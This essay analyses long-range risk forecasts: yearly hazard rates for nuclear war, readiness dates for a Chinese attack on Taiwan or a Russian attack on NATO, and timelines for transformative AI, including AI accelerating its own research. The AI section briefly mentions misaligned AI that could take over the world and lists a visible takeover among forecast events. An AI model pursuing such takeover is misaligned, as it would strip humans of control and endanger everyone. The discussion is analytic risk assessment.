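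The reader's reply exposes a weakness in Cerf's position. He says that any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange is unacceptable, but every policy on offer carries some risk. Nye thinks that a country that disarmed alone might embolden aggressors. To choose between keeping the weapons, reducing them and giving them up, people need at least a rough idea of which is most dangerous.

Cerf is right that estimates this uncertain won't persuade anyone determined to disagree, but they do make it clearer what the disagreement is about. Hellman quotes two former American defence secretaries. James Schlesinger expected the United States to need a strong nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity", and Robert McNamara said that the combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons "will destroy nations". McNamara gave no date, so his statement fits a time horizon of 100,000 years as well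 as one of 100. Hellman takes his own 1% estimate as showing that McNamara was right, but the cause for alarm comes from that estimate rather than from McNamara's statement.

### Coins and loaded dice

Hellman thinks it reasonable to apply his estimate of 1% a year to the next several decades, but he expects major events to change the risk over longer periods. He also thinks the risk varies from year to year, and that the worst month of 1962 probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He uses a constant rate because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

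Some advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons do extend the rate indefinitely. As Nye describes their argument, a coin tossed ten times has a 99.9% chance of coming up heads at least once, and likewise a 1% chance of nuclear war in the next 40 years "becomes 99 percent after eight thousand years". His coin figure is correct, but the chance of war after 8,000 years would be about 87%. That span contains 200 periods of 40 years, and the chance of avoiding war in all of them is 0.99 to the 200th power, or 13%. Reaching 99% would take some 18,000 years. The error doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the probability continuing to rise towards 100%.

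Nye replies that human affairs are less like coins than like loaded dice, because one throw can change the odds on the next. He says nuclear war was less likely in 1963 than in 1962 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened leaders and they had learned from it. He infers from the history since 1945 that the yearly probability of nuclear war is not at the high end of the possible range. In May 2025 Nye called the period since Hiroshima and Nagasaki one of "surprising nuclear stability, so far".

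Nye is right that the years are connected, but this alone doesn't defeat the argument for inevitability, because the hazard rate for 1963 already includes the lessons of 1962. To defeat it, he needs the rate to fall fast enough for the yearly risks to add up to a finite total.

His earlier column, The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), gives an example. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, calculated that if the risk is 1% this year and falls each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the probability that nuclear war ever happens is 5%. If the risk halved every year instead, the yearly risks would add up to only 2%, even though, as advocates of abolition point out, the risk would never reach zero.

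| Fall in the yearly risk, starting from 1% | Chance of war within 50 years | Chance of war ever |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 2% | 2% |
| 20% a year | 5% | 5% |
| 5% a year | 17% | 18% |
| 1% a year | 33% | 63% |
| none | 39% | 100% |

Nuclear war is not inevitable if the risk falls by a steady percentage each year. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* allows for this by saying that a very low yearly likelihood makes nuclear war nearly certain eventually if that likelihood is "nondecreasing".

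But the fast rates of decline are hard to believe. If the risk halved every year, in twenty years it would be about one in 100 million a year, which is Hellman's figure for an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction. On Garwin's assumption, it would be one in seven million after fifty years. For the risk to fall that far, countries that still had thousands of warheads would have to become almost incapable of fighting a nuclear war. Nye's dice can also be loaded towards war, since a crisis may leave leaders angrier, or convinced that the other side will always back down. A fall of 1% a year seems more realistic than one of 20%, and it leaves the chance of war within fifty years at 33%, not much below the 39% for a constant risk.

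A constant yearly risk does not make nuclear war inevitable, because the danger could end first. If each year there is a 1% chance of nuclear war and a 1% chance that nuclear weapons become permanently harmless or obsolete, the chance that war comes first is 50%.

### Leaving it to the next generation

Matthew Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, writes that any event with a non-zero probability is almost inevitable, given enough time. This has the mathematical flaw that Nye points out. But Rendall mainly claims that nuclear war is nearly certain in the long run "if nothing is done", and he accepts that political or technological change could prevent it. He hopes that states can make war unlikely enough to get through the next few centuries. For a 90% chance of surviving 300 years, they would have to hold the yearly risk to about 0.035%, roughly a thirtieth of Hellman's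 estimate. Nye's example of 1% in 40 years would be low enough, so the two disagree less about probability theory than about how dangerous the world is now and whether anyone is making it safer.

Rendall asks why governments tolerate a policy they have reason to think will end in disaster. He calls deterrence a "front-loaded good". Countries with nuclear weapons immediately gain status and, many people believe, a lower risk of conventional war, while most of the expected harm falls on people who haven't been born. Each successive generation can reasonably judge that deterrence is worth the risk to itself, until the war comes. If the hazard is constant, then under the start-now rule each generation has as much reason to wait as the one before. Politicians have even less reason to act, because at 1% a year the chance of war in a four-year term is only about 4%.

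This explains the delay better if the yearly risk is low. At Nye's 1% in 40 years, someone with fifty years to live has about a 1% chance of seeing a nuclear war, so leaving the problem to others is selfish but makes sense. At Hellman's 1% a year, the chance is 39%, so even a selfish person should be very worried. Rendall therefore also draws on psychology to argue that people underrate disasters they haven't experienced and take a long run without one as proof of safety, as NASA officials did before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

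Surveys suggest that many people think the danger is high. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them in their lifetimes at close to 50%. For someone with fifty years left, that is about 1.4% a year, near Hellman's figure, though some respondents were probably thinking of terrorism. In the 1980s, large minorities of Americans thought nuclear war likely within ten years. In Russia in 1999, 29% said a third world war was inevitable. Yet few people have treated the problem as urgent. In May 2022, less than three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans named inflation as their country's most serious problem by a wide margin.

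Rendall thinks this is partly because people don't expect the war soon. He cites a 1986 study by Schuman and colleagues, who asked Americans why they had not chosen nuclear war as the country's most important danger. The most common explanation was that it was "something to worry about for the distant future", whereas unemployment, inflation or budget cuts were already a problem. A British study from the same decade found that many people thought nuclear war probable in the long run but saw deterrence as the best available way to keep the peace for as long as possible.

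This evidence is suggestive but thin. The Americans were explaining a choice they had already made, and nobody seems to have asked them when they expected a war. Some people who expected war soon did nothing either. In a survey of University of New Hampshire students in the 1980s, 44% thought there was at least an even chance of nuclear war before 2000, and 88% did not expect or want to survive one. Over half were involved in other social and political causes, but only 12% in any related to the nuclear arms race. Students who expect to die in a war within about fifteen years do not think of it as distant. They may have felt that they could do nothing about it, which Rendall accepts as another part of the explanation.

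Rendall recommends that experts talk less about the low probability of nuclear war in the short run and more about its inevitability in the long run. His own evidence suggests this is poor advice, because the British respondents already thought war probable in the long run and were content to postpone it. Hellman's figures for the lifetime of a child born today seem more likely to move people who think of the danger as distant. They may not move people who feel powerless, and they could increase support for keeping nuclear weapons, which neither man wants. Surveys show that Americans and Russians would like all countries to disarm together but doubt that this can happen, and the Americans who see the greatest threat of a nuclear attack are the keenest to keep their country's weapons.

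## Are the dates given for an attack on Taiwan or NATO forecasts?

Few people now name a year for nuclear war, as Snow did, but many name 2027 for a Chinese attack on Taiwan. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy off its south-eastern coast, and has never ruled out taking it by force. American generals have planned around 2027, and the date has helped direct billions of dollars to US forces in the Pacific. Most of the officials who made the year famous were giving a *readiness date*, the date by which a government wants its armed forces to be able to act, even if it never decides to attack.

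### From "the next six years" to 2027

On 9 March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of US Indo-Pacific Command, testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Dan Sullivan asked him how China's recent actions, such as crushing dissent in Hong Kong, affected his "timeline" for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Davidson replied that China wanted to supplant American leadership by 2050 and might be trying to do it sooner. He said that Taiwan was one of its earlier ambitions and that "the threat is manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years".

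Davidson's answer could mean that China will attack within six years, that it will become able to, or only that the danger will become obvious. He gave no probability and mentioned neither an invasion nor the year 2027. He began by citing the growing numbers of Chinese ships, aircraft and rockets, which suggests he was thinking mainly of capability. A few minutes earlier, he had told Sullivan that Congress should fully fund a $4.6 billion programme for American forces in the Pacific. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Beijing accused him of hyping the threat to inflate the defence budget.

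Journalists immediately took Davidson's testimony to mean that China could invade within six years. The Taipei Times report opened with that claim, and Inquirer News' *Top US commander fears Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2027* added the six years to 2021. Summaries of the testimony still conflict. Davidson told senators that China "would attempt to seize Taiwan as early as 2027", according to Defense One's *Three ‘meta trends’ are reshaping warfare, INDOPACOM commander says* (2026), but The American Legion's *U.S. Army Pacific plans for possibility of war over Taiwan next year* (2026) reports him as saying that China was on course to have the capacity by then.

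The year 2027 also has a Chinese origin. In October 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee announced a goal for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to reach by its hundredth anniversary that year. CSIS's *Conflating Chinese Military Modernization Goals with a Timeline for Compelling Taiwan*, an essay from a Washington think tank, describes the published details as largely boilerplate about faster modernisation. They left the PLA's older goals for 2035 and mid-century in place. General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer, was much more specific. He told Congress that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had called on the military in a speech to "develop capabilities to seize Taiwan and move it from 2035 to 2027". According to Defense News' *How DC became obsessed with a potential 2027 Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2024), American officials had not shared the text of that speech, so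 nobody outside government could check his reading of it.

William Burns, then director of the CIA, was the most careful to distinguish being ready to invade from deciding to. In February 2023, in CBS News' *Transcript* (2023), he said Xi had told the PLA "to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan", but that this "doesn't mean that he's decided to invade in 2027 or any other year". He thought Xi and his generals doubted they could do it, and that the risk would probably grow later in the decade and into the next. Burns had made the same distinction at Georgetown University a few weeks earlier. Radio Free Asia's *CIA director* (2023) described China in its headline as "readying for Taiwan invasion by 2027", which many readers would take as a date for the invasion.

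News outlets also described a Pentagon report of December 2025 in different ways. According to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026), the Pentagon believed China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) called this a projection that Beijing wanted to take the island by force as early as 2027. Readers of The Star's version would think American intelligence had changed its mind when it later reported that China had no plan to invade in 2027.

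General Mike Minihan, the head of the US Air Mobility Command, did make a forecast. In a memo that leaked in early 2023, he wrote that his gut told him the United States would fight China in 2025. He added "I hope I am wrong", and no such war took place that year. After the leak, Pentagon officials began to say that conflict was "neither imminent nor inevitable". That November, according to an American official, Xi complained at a summit about reports that China was planning military action in 2027 or 2035, and said "There are no such plans". His denial is weak evidence, because a leader planning a surprise attack would say the same.

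### What American officials thought in late 2026

In its annual threat assessment, published in March, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) judged that China's leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification, though China publicly insists on achieving it by 2049. The economist John Quiggin welcomed this in *The Davidson window closes* (2026), subtitled "China was never going to invade Taiwan in 2027". That may be true, but it goes beyond the assessment, which described China's plans in early 2026 and can't show what they were in 2021. The lack of a plan also doesn't rule out an attack. The CSIS essay points out that Beijing might invade before it was ready if it thought Taiwan was moving towards formal independence.

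On 1 October Reuters reported that officials thought an invasion of Taiwan before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028* (2026), gives two main reasons. An anti-corruption campaign has delayed the PLA's preparations and left a military commission that used to have seven members with only two active ones, including Xi. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election, because some Chinese officials hope for a government more open to unification. One American official said 2028 "becomes pretty sporty" if the governing party wins a fourth term.

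The second reason is an example of option value. An invasion can't be undone, and by waiting for the election Beijing will learn whether it might get what it wants without invading. But this reason for waiting expires in 2028, so the officials still saw a danger, only a later one. In *Why 2027 Is a Marker, Not a Deadline* (2026), Ketagalan Media complains that each feared date for Taiwan is soon replaced by another. That is a fair complaint about headlines, but a forecaster who moves the date to 2028 because of the election has at least given a reason that others can check.

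General Ronald Clark, the commander of US Army Pacific, was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped him prepare for the hearing. On 27 October, Clark said the threat was "still valid" and described the six-year period as "snapping the chalk line to say we need to be ready by this date". He was using a date for the Chinese army's readiness as a deadline for his own army. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reports that he stressed he was not predicting an invasion next year.

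Admiral Sam Paparo, who now holds Davidson's old command, dislikes even that use of the date. According to Altman (2026), in *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*, he said on 5 December that he had always avoided treating 2027 as "a sell by or a go by date". In January he had distinguished between a "war of necessity", which China could fight at any time, and a "war of choice", which could come at any time after August 2027. The danger of a date, he said, was that Americans would treat the years before it as a holiday. In December he thought any Chinese declaration of readiness would be largely political, and it was more useful to ask how confident China's leaders were. He said they were becoming more confident. In eighteen months China had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and 800 ballistic missiles.

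Paparo and a US official who spoke to Reuters gave accounts of China's 2025 exercises that are hard to reconcile. The official said the exercises had been smaller and less threatening than in recent years, and suggested that Chinese officers were dissatisfied with their readiness. Paparo said the 2026 training was the largest he had seen from China and that 2025 had held the previous record. They may have been counting different exercises. Both could also be right about the trend, since factories can deliver missiles on schedule while a purge removes the commanders who would have to coordinate them in a landing.

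### Four questions that share a date

Much of the confusion about 2027 comes from treating answers to four separate questions as if they were answers to one.

| | Can China take Taiwan by force? | Has it decided to? | Will it do so by a given date? | By when must others be ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns, 2023 | Xi wants to be able to by 2027 but has doubts | The order to be ready doesn't show it | No date, but the risk grows | – |
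| Intelligence assessment, March 2026 | Progress is steady but uneven | No current plan for 2027 | No fixed timeline | – |
| Reuters' sources, October 2026 | Not yet ready | Waiting for the 2028 election | Unlikely before 2028 | – |
| Clark, October 2026 | Assume so from 2027 | Possibly | No forecast | 2027 |
| Paparo, 2026 | Increasingly confident | – | War possible at any time | Every day |

People who agree about the state of China's forces can still disagree about whether an invasion is near. *Xi Jinping’s Taiwan Dashboard*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, treats military readiness as only one of thirteen things Xi must weigh. It concludes that an invasion is likely within one to three years, because a longer delay would weaken Xi and China on eleven of the thirteen. Reuters' sources thought Beijing had good reason to wait. This disagreement is about whether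 waiting helps China, so a better count of landing craft wouldn't settle it.

Burns said that by the autumn of 2021, Vladimir Putin had convinced himself that his window for controlling Ukraine was closing. Putin also believed that Ukraine was weak, the West was distracted and his modernised army could win quickly. Burns called each of those assumptions profoundly flawed, but Putin still invaded. A country can therefore attack before it is able to win, which supports Paparo's interest in confidence, so a correct forecast of when China will be ready could be a poor forecast of when it will act.

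The fourth question can be answered with the least certainty about the others. By the start-now rule, Clark can reasonably want his forces ready by 2027 even if an attack that year is improbable, because the loss would be enormous and preparations take a long time. The expected date matters more to what he should buy. The CSIS essay explains that if war is more likely soon, commanders should move existing forces to the region and delay retiring old equipment. If it is more likely in the 2030s, they can spend more on technology that takes years to develop. Both would have to be funded partly from the same money. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned against "eating our seed corn", by which he meant concentrating on the near term in ways that reduce later strength.

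### Turning end dates into yearly risks

Forecasts with different end dates are easier to compare as yearly risks. If F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative probabilities at two dates n years apart, the average hazard rate between them is

1 − [(1 − F₂)/(1 − F₁)]^(1/n)

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecasting platform gives a 3% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027, 15% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2035. The yearly risk is then 3% in 2027, 4.3% from 2028 to 2030 and 3.8% after that. The last figure is ten times the first mostly because it covers nine years instead of one, but someone who saw only those two figures might think the danger was about to grow tenfold.

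Forecasts in words are harder to convert into yearly risks. If "likely within three years" means a chance of at least 50%, the yearly risk is at least 21%. On American intelligence analysts' official scale, "unlikely" means 20–45%. Reuters' sources may not have been using that scale, but if they were, a 20–45% chance over the fifteen months from October 2026 to the end of 2027 is a yearly risk of 16–38%. An official who thinks an invasion unlikely by the end of 2027 could therefore put the yearly risk higher than a writer who thinks one likely within three years.

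Surveys of experts often report the share of respondents who agree with a statement, which readers can mistake for the probability that it is true. In the Atlantic Council's Global Foresight 2025 survey, 65% of respondents agreed that China would try to retake Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% a year earlier. If everyone who agreed thought it more likely than not, and everyone else didn't, the average probability could be anywhere from 33% to 83%, or a yearly risk of 4% to 16%. The rise from 50% to 65% may also exaggerate the change in opinion, because a respondent whose estimate rose from 48% to 52% would switch from not agreeing to agreeing.

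If China does not invade Taiwan in 2027, that will do little to settle who was right. Someone who began the year thinking a yearly risk of 4% and one of 21% equally likely should end it about 55% confident in the lower figure. The lack of an invasion would not count against Burns, because he never said China would attack that year.

### Russia and 2029

European officials have given several dates for a possible Russian attack on a NATO country. In January 2024 the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said his experts thought an attack could become possible in five to eight years. That June he told parliament that Germany had to be ready for war by 2029. General Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces, explained the date to the BBC in June 2025. He said Russia was producing around 1,500 main battle tanks a year, and that some were going into storage or to new units facing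 west rather than to Ukraine. Like Paparo, he warned that nobody could guarantee an attack wouldn't come earlier. The same month NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said Russia could be ready to use force against the alliance within five years.

Denmark's military intelligence service gave a more detailed estimate in February 2025, counting from when the fighting in Ukraine stops or freezes. It thought Russia could fight a local war with a neighbour after about six months and a regional war around the Baltic Sea after about two years. After about five years, Russia could be ready for a large-scale war in Europe if the United States stayed out. The service assumed that NATO wouldn't rearm in the meantime, and it did not claim that Russia had decided to attack.

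The Danish estimate has no calendar date because its five years begin only when the war in Ukraine stops. The war was still going on in December 2026, so the five years could not end before late 2031. Pistorius's deadline is still 2029. Newspapers that put the two side by side as "about 2029" or "within five years" are comparing a date with a duration.

The American threat assessment, by contrast, warns that the risk of direct conflict between Russian and NATO forces, whether accidental or deliberate, grows the longer the war in Ukraine continues. A ceasefire would reduce that risk but start the Danish timeline. These views are compatible if the yearly risk would fall when the fighting stopped and rise again as Russia rebuilt its army. But someone who worries mainly about escalation will want a ceasefire sooner than someone who worries mainly about how Russia would use the pause.

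Putin has repeatedly dismissed the idea that Russia will attack NATO as nonsense. Tulsi Gabbard, as US director of national intelligence, wrote in December 2025 that Russia lacked the capability to conquer and occupy Ukraine, let alone Europe. Her point counts against a forecast of a Russian march across the continent, but much less against Breuer's fear of an attack on the Baltic states, because seizing a border town to test whether NATO would respond takes far fewer troops than occupying a country. Comparing the two sides' dates is useful only if they agree on what counts as an attack.

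In the Atlantic Council's survey, 45% of respondents expected direct military conflict between Russia and NATO within ten years. That implies a yearly risk of between 2.5% and 12%, on the same assumptions as before. This risk includes clashes that neither side planned, so the risk of a deliberate Russian invasion must be lower.

### When preparing for a date changes what happens

In November 2026 Davidson looked back at his warning on a podcast. According to the Taiwanese news report *2027「戴維森窗口」將至 戴維森：「希望我是錯的」* (吳, 2026), he said he hoped he was wrong. Being wrong, he added, would mean that the measures the United States and other governments had taken had worked and there had been no war. He mentioned American missile systems in the Philippines, the doubling of Japan's defence spending from 1% to 2% of its economy, and Taiwan's extension of military service to one year.

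Davidson's warning affected preparations for an attack. A Republican congressional aide told Defense News that you could "draw a direct line" from his comments to military financing for Taiwan. Taiwan's annual military exercise has simulated a 2027 attack, according to Domino Theory's *Is China Invading Taiwan in 2027?*. If these preparations made an attack less attractive to Beijing and 2027 passes without one, the warning would be part of the reason, so it would be unfair to count the outcome fully against Davidson.

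But Davidson can't count the absence of an attack in his favour either. Suppose that his theory put the chance of an attack by the end of 2027 at 40% without the preparations and 10% with them, while a sceptic put it at 2% in both cases. An observer who starts with even odds between them should be 48% confident in Davidson's theory if the preparations go ahead and no attack comes. Without the preparations, the same quiet period would have cut that confidence to 38%. The preparations greatly reduce how much a quiet period counts against Davidson's theory, but it still slightly favours the sceptic, who thought an attack less likely.

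On these figures, there is only about a 16% chance that the preparations prevented an attack. Without them there probably would have been no attack anyway, either because the sceptic is right or because Davidson's theory is right but peace, which it gave a 60% chance, would have held. Davidson is therefore wrong to say that peace would mean the measures had worked. Preparing could still have been the right decision, because a 15% chance of averting a war between great powers is worth a great deal of money.

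The reasons officials give for the quiet are better evidence about deterrence than the quiet itself. Reuters' sources attributed it mainly to China's purge and Taiwan's election, neither of which was an American achievement. They also described an invasion as perhaps the hardest military operation since the Normandy landings. Taiwan's defences and the prospect of American intervention add to that difficulty. The threat assessment also lists possible American intervention among the things Beijing will almost certainly consider. Deterrence therefore probably contributes to China's caution, but it is much less clear how much of that deterrence came from measures taken after 2021.

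Preparing for a date can also make an attack more likely. If Chinese leaders think Taiwan will be much harder to take in 2030 than in 2027, they have a reason to act before the new weapons arrive, as Putin did when he thought he was running out of time. Beijing can also use the date to put pressure on Taiwan's partners. Surangel Whipps, the president of Palau, a Pacific island state that recognises Taiwan, told a conference in January that China reminds his country that "2027 is coming soon, and soon you won't have a partner".

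The same problem affects the European warnings. The Danish estimate applied only if NATO did not rearm, and in June 2025 its members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. If they keep that promise and Russia doesn't attack, nobody will be able to check what Russia would have done if NATO had not rearmed.

Some preparations, however, can't have deterred anyone much yet, because they haven't happened. In *‘Davidson Window’ Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong* (Altman, 2026), Davidson urges the United States to deliver military aid to Taiwan before an invasion rather than after one starts. Since May, President Trump has held off on approving an arms package worth about $14 billion, which he has called a "negotiating chip".

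## How far apart are forecasts of transformative AI?

Forecasters of transformative AI disagree by decades, but they are often forecasting different events. *Broad timelines*, Ord's essay of March 2026, gives three forecasters' median dates, each for a different event. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, for AI that matches top human experts. Ord's was 2038, for AI that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers didn't intend). Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

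Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, put the chance of expert-level AI before 2028 at 35–65% in November, assuming that nobody deliberately slows it down. Ord's median was still 2038 when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July, before the evidence that persuaded Kokotajlo's group came out in November. That month *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

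| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | by March 2026 | AI fully automates remote work | median 2045 |
| Ord | March 2026, same median in July | AI could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | median 2038, middle 80% from 3 to 100 years away |
| Kokotajlo | by March 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | median 2030, middle 80% from 2027 to after 2050 |
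| Kokotajlo's group | November 2026 | much the same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI can take over AI research | a little under 50% in 2027 |

Some of these events could happen years after others. Suppose AI becomes able to do all remote work in 2035 and employers take ten years to automate it. A forecaster who predicted the ability for 2035 and one who predicted the automation for 2045 would both be right. Mowshowitz lists other events people may have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death.

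A definition also becomes harder to apply as the event it describes gets closer. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see it from the valley and plan for it, but once they are in the thickening mist they can't agree on when they entered it. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing AI already counted as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but accepts that the question is debatable.

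### How much do the forecasts overlap?

In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but all three distributions had an early peak and a long tail, and they overlapped a good deal. By March 2026 Kokotajlo's estimate had moved later and Erdil's had moved earlier.

Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts of March 2026 also overlap, as the next table shows. Ord's essay divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term. The figures for Ord come from a smooth curve through his median and the two ends of his 80% interval. The curve gives a 21% chance within five years, close to the one in five that Ord states.

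| Period | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 9% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 21% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 16% |
| Later, or never | 24% | 54% |

Adding up the smaller figure in each row gives 67%, so the two forecasts had about two-thirds of their probability in common.

This is why two people can seem to contradict each other when they don't. One says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and the other says that ten to twenty years is more likely than a few. Ord's curve gives a 10% chance within three years and about 19% between ten and twenty, so both are right. The first person is probably thinking about how much a 10% chance matters, while the second is only comparing probabilities. The curve also gives 33% to the years from three to ten and 38% to a wait of more than twenty, which neither person mentions. The second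 person is wrong on Kokotajlo's March figures, which put more probability on the years before 2029 than on all those after 2036.

Colleagues who work with the same model can also disagree, mostly about how late a milestone might arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave an August forecast of when the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The dates by which they gave this a 10% chance all fell in the first half of 2027. Their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and their 90% dates from April 2030 to October 2070.

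Kokotajlo and Ord were further apart by November than in March. Ord's interval implies less than a 10% chance of transformative AI before March 2029, and an even lower chance before 2028. Kokotajlo's group now gives expert-level AI a 35–65% chance before 2028. Their definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

The forecast of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is harder to reconcile with the others. He wrote in February 2025 that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". He differed from Kokotajlo mainly in how sure he was. A year later Kokotajlo, who is famous for expecting AI soon, still thought there was an even chance that it would take until after 2030.

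### What "long" used to mean

Ord summarises an essay by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, on how the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have shifted. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in ten to twenty years and argued that work should start at once because preparation might take that long. People with long timelines thought AGI was more than thirty years away, if it came this century at all, and considered such work premature. Many in the second group now expect it in ten to twenty years, the same period that the first group had given as a reason to start.

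Other forecasts have moved the same way. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five over a five-year period. Only five years of that drop are due to time passing. AI researchers in a large 2023 survey gave timelines about 30% shorter than those surveyed in 2022, although the combined forecasts still had 80% intervals ranging from years to centuries. The Metaculus distribution in Ord's essay is also very broad, with the same early peak and long tail as the others.

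### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The largest reason for the recent gap is disagreement about whether AI can do the research that improves AI. If it can, each generation of models will help build the next one faster, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for signs of this at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

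Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if AI has doubled the rate of progress while training computation has grown no faster than before, researchers must be finding better algorithms perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. A model's capability depends on both its training computation and the efficiency of its algorithms, so better algorithms would have to supply all of the acceleration. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

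Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)

If experimental computing power stays on its old trend, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speedup to perhaps ten times. Cotra notes that this is close to the roughly twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff report getting from AI.

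In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts the role that METR's findings give to AI, after at first endorsing them. The figure of twelve comes from informal Slack polls in which staff replied with emojis. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than lose its best models. The calculation assumes that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so a sevenfold speed-up is worth as much as 49 times the staff. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times under the same assumption.

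But OpenAI asked what they would give up to use its newest models instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. The answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed, so 1.3 underestimates what AI adds in total. Tadepalli also thinks the true speed-up at Anthropic was slightly higher than the survey implies.

Other evidence suggests that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The August forecast by Lifland and colleagues cites a METR study that measured a coding speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, while an Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4 times. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2 times.

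Tadepalli's other main objection is that faster growth in computing power for experiments could explain part of the acceleration. METR found that faster growth in training computation explained little of it, but didn't rule out faster growth in experimental computing power. If that had grown at twice its usual rate, it would have raised overall progress by 24% without any help from AI. Companies have good reason to give more computing power to researchers who become more productive, so Tadepalli expects this to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does. Google DeepMind's recent progress also counts against AI being decisive. Its public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although Tadepalli had assumed that both rivals had better internal models to help with their research.

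These are good reasons to doubt that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is how Kokotajlo's group reads METR's figures, but they don't show that AI has had little effect. The group had its own reason for caution, because even its most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November. Such a large surprise should make forecasters doubt the measurement as well as their model, but the group looked for faults in the model and largely accepted METR's estimate.

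They then used several methods to forecast when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasts ranged from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Most of the methods use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. If those inputs are wrong, most of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

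Ord accepts that AI could start to improve itself very quickly, but thinks it probably won't. He thinks this depends on the kind of research needed for progress. AI may already be able to make small changes to existing designs and keep the ones that work. It hasn't yet shown that it can produce rare ideas as important as neural networks. METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, but a shortage of such ideas might not show up in a year of data.

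### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

An AI that can replace Anthropic's researchers may still be unable to replace lawyers or managers. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines usually expect progress to slow between replacing researchers and replacing other workers, because AI companies would have to collect data from fields outside AI research. METR's report on Anthropic has no evidence about this slowdown, so forecasters who disagree about it could accept every figure in the report and still be decades apart.

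METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes skilled people, for a model to succeed at it half the time. METR calls this length the model's "time horizon", which is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast. The paper reported on 20 November that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

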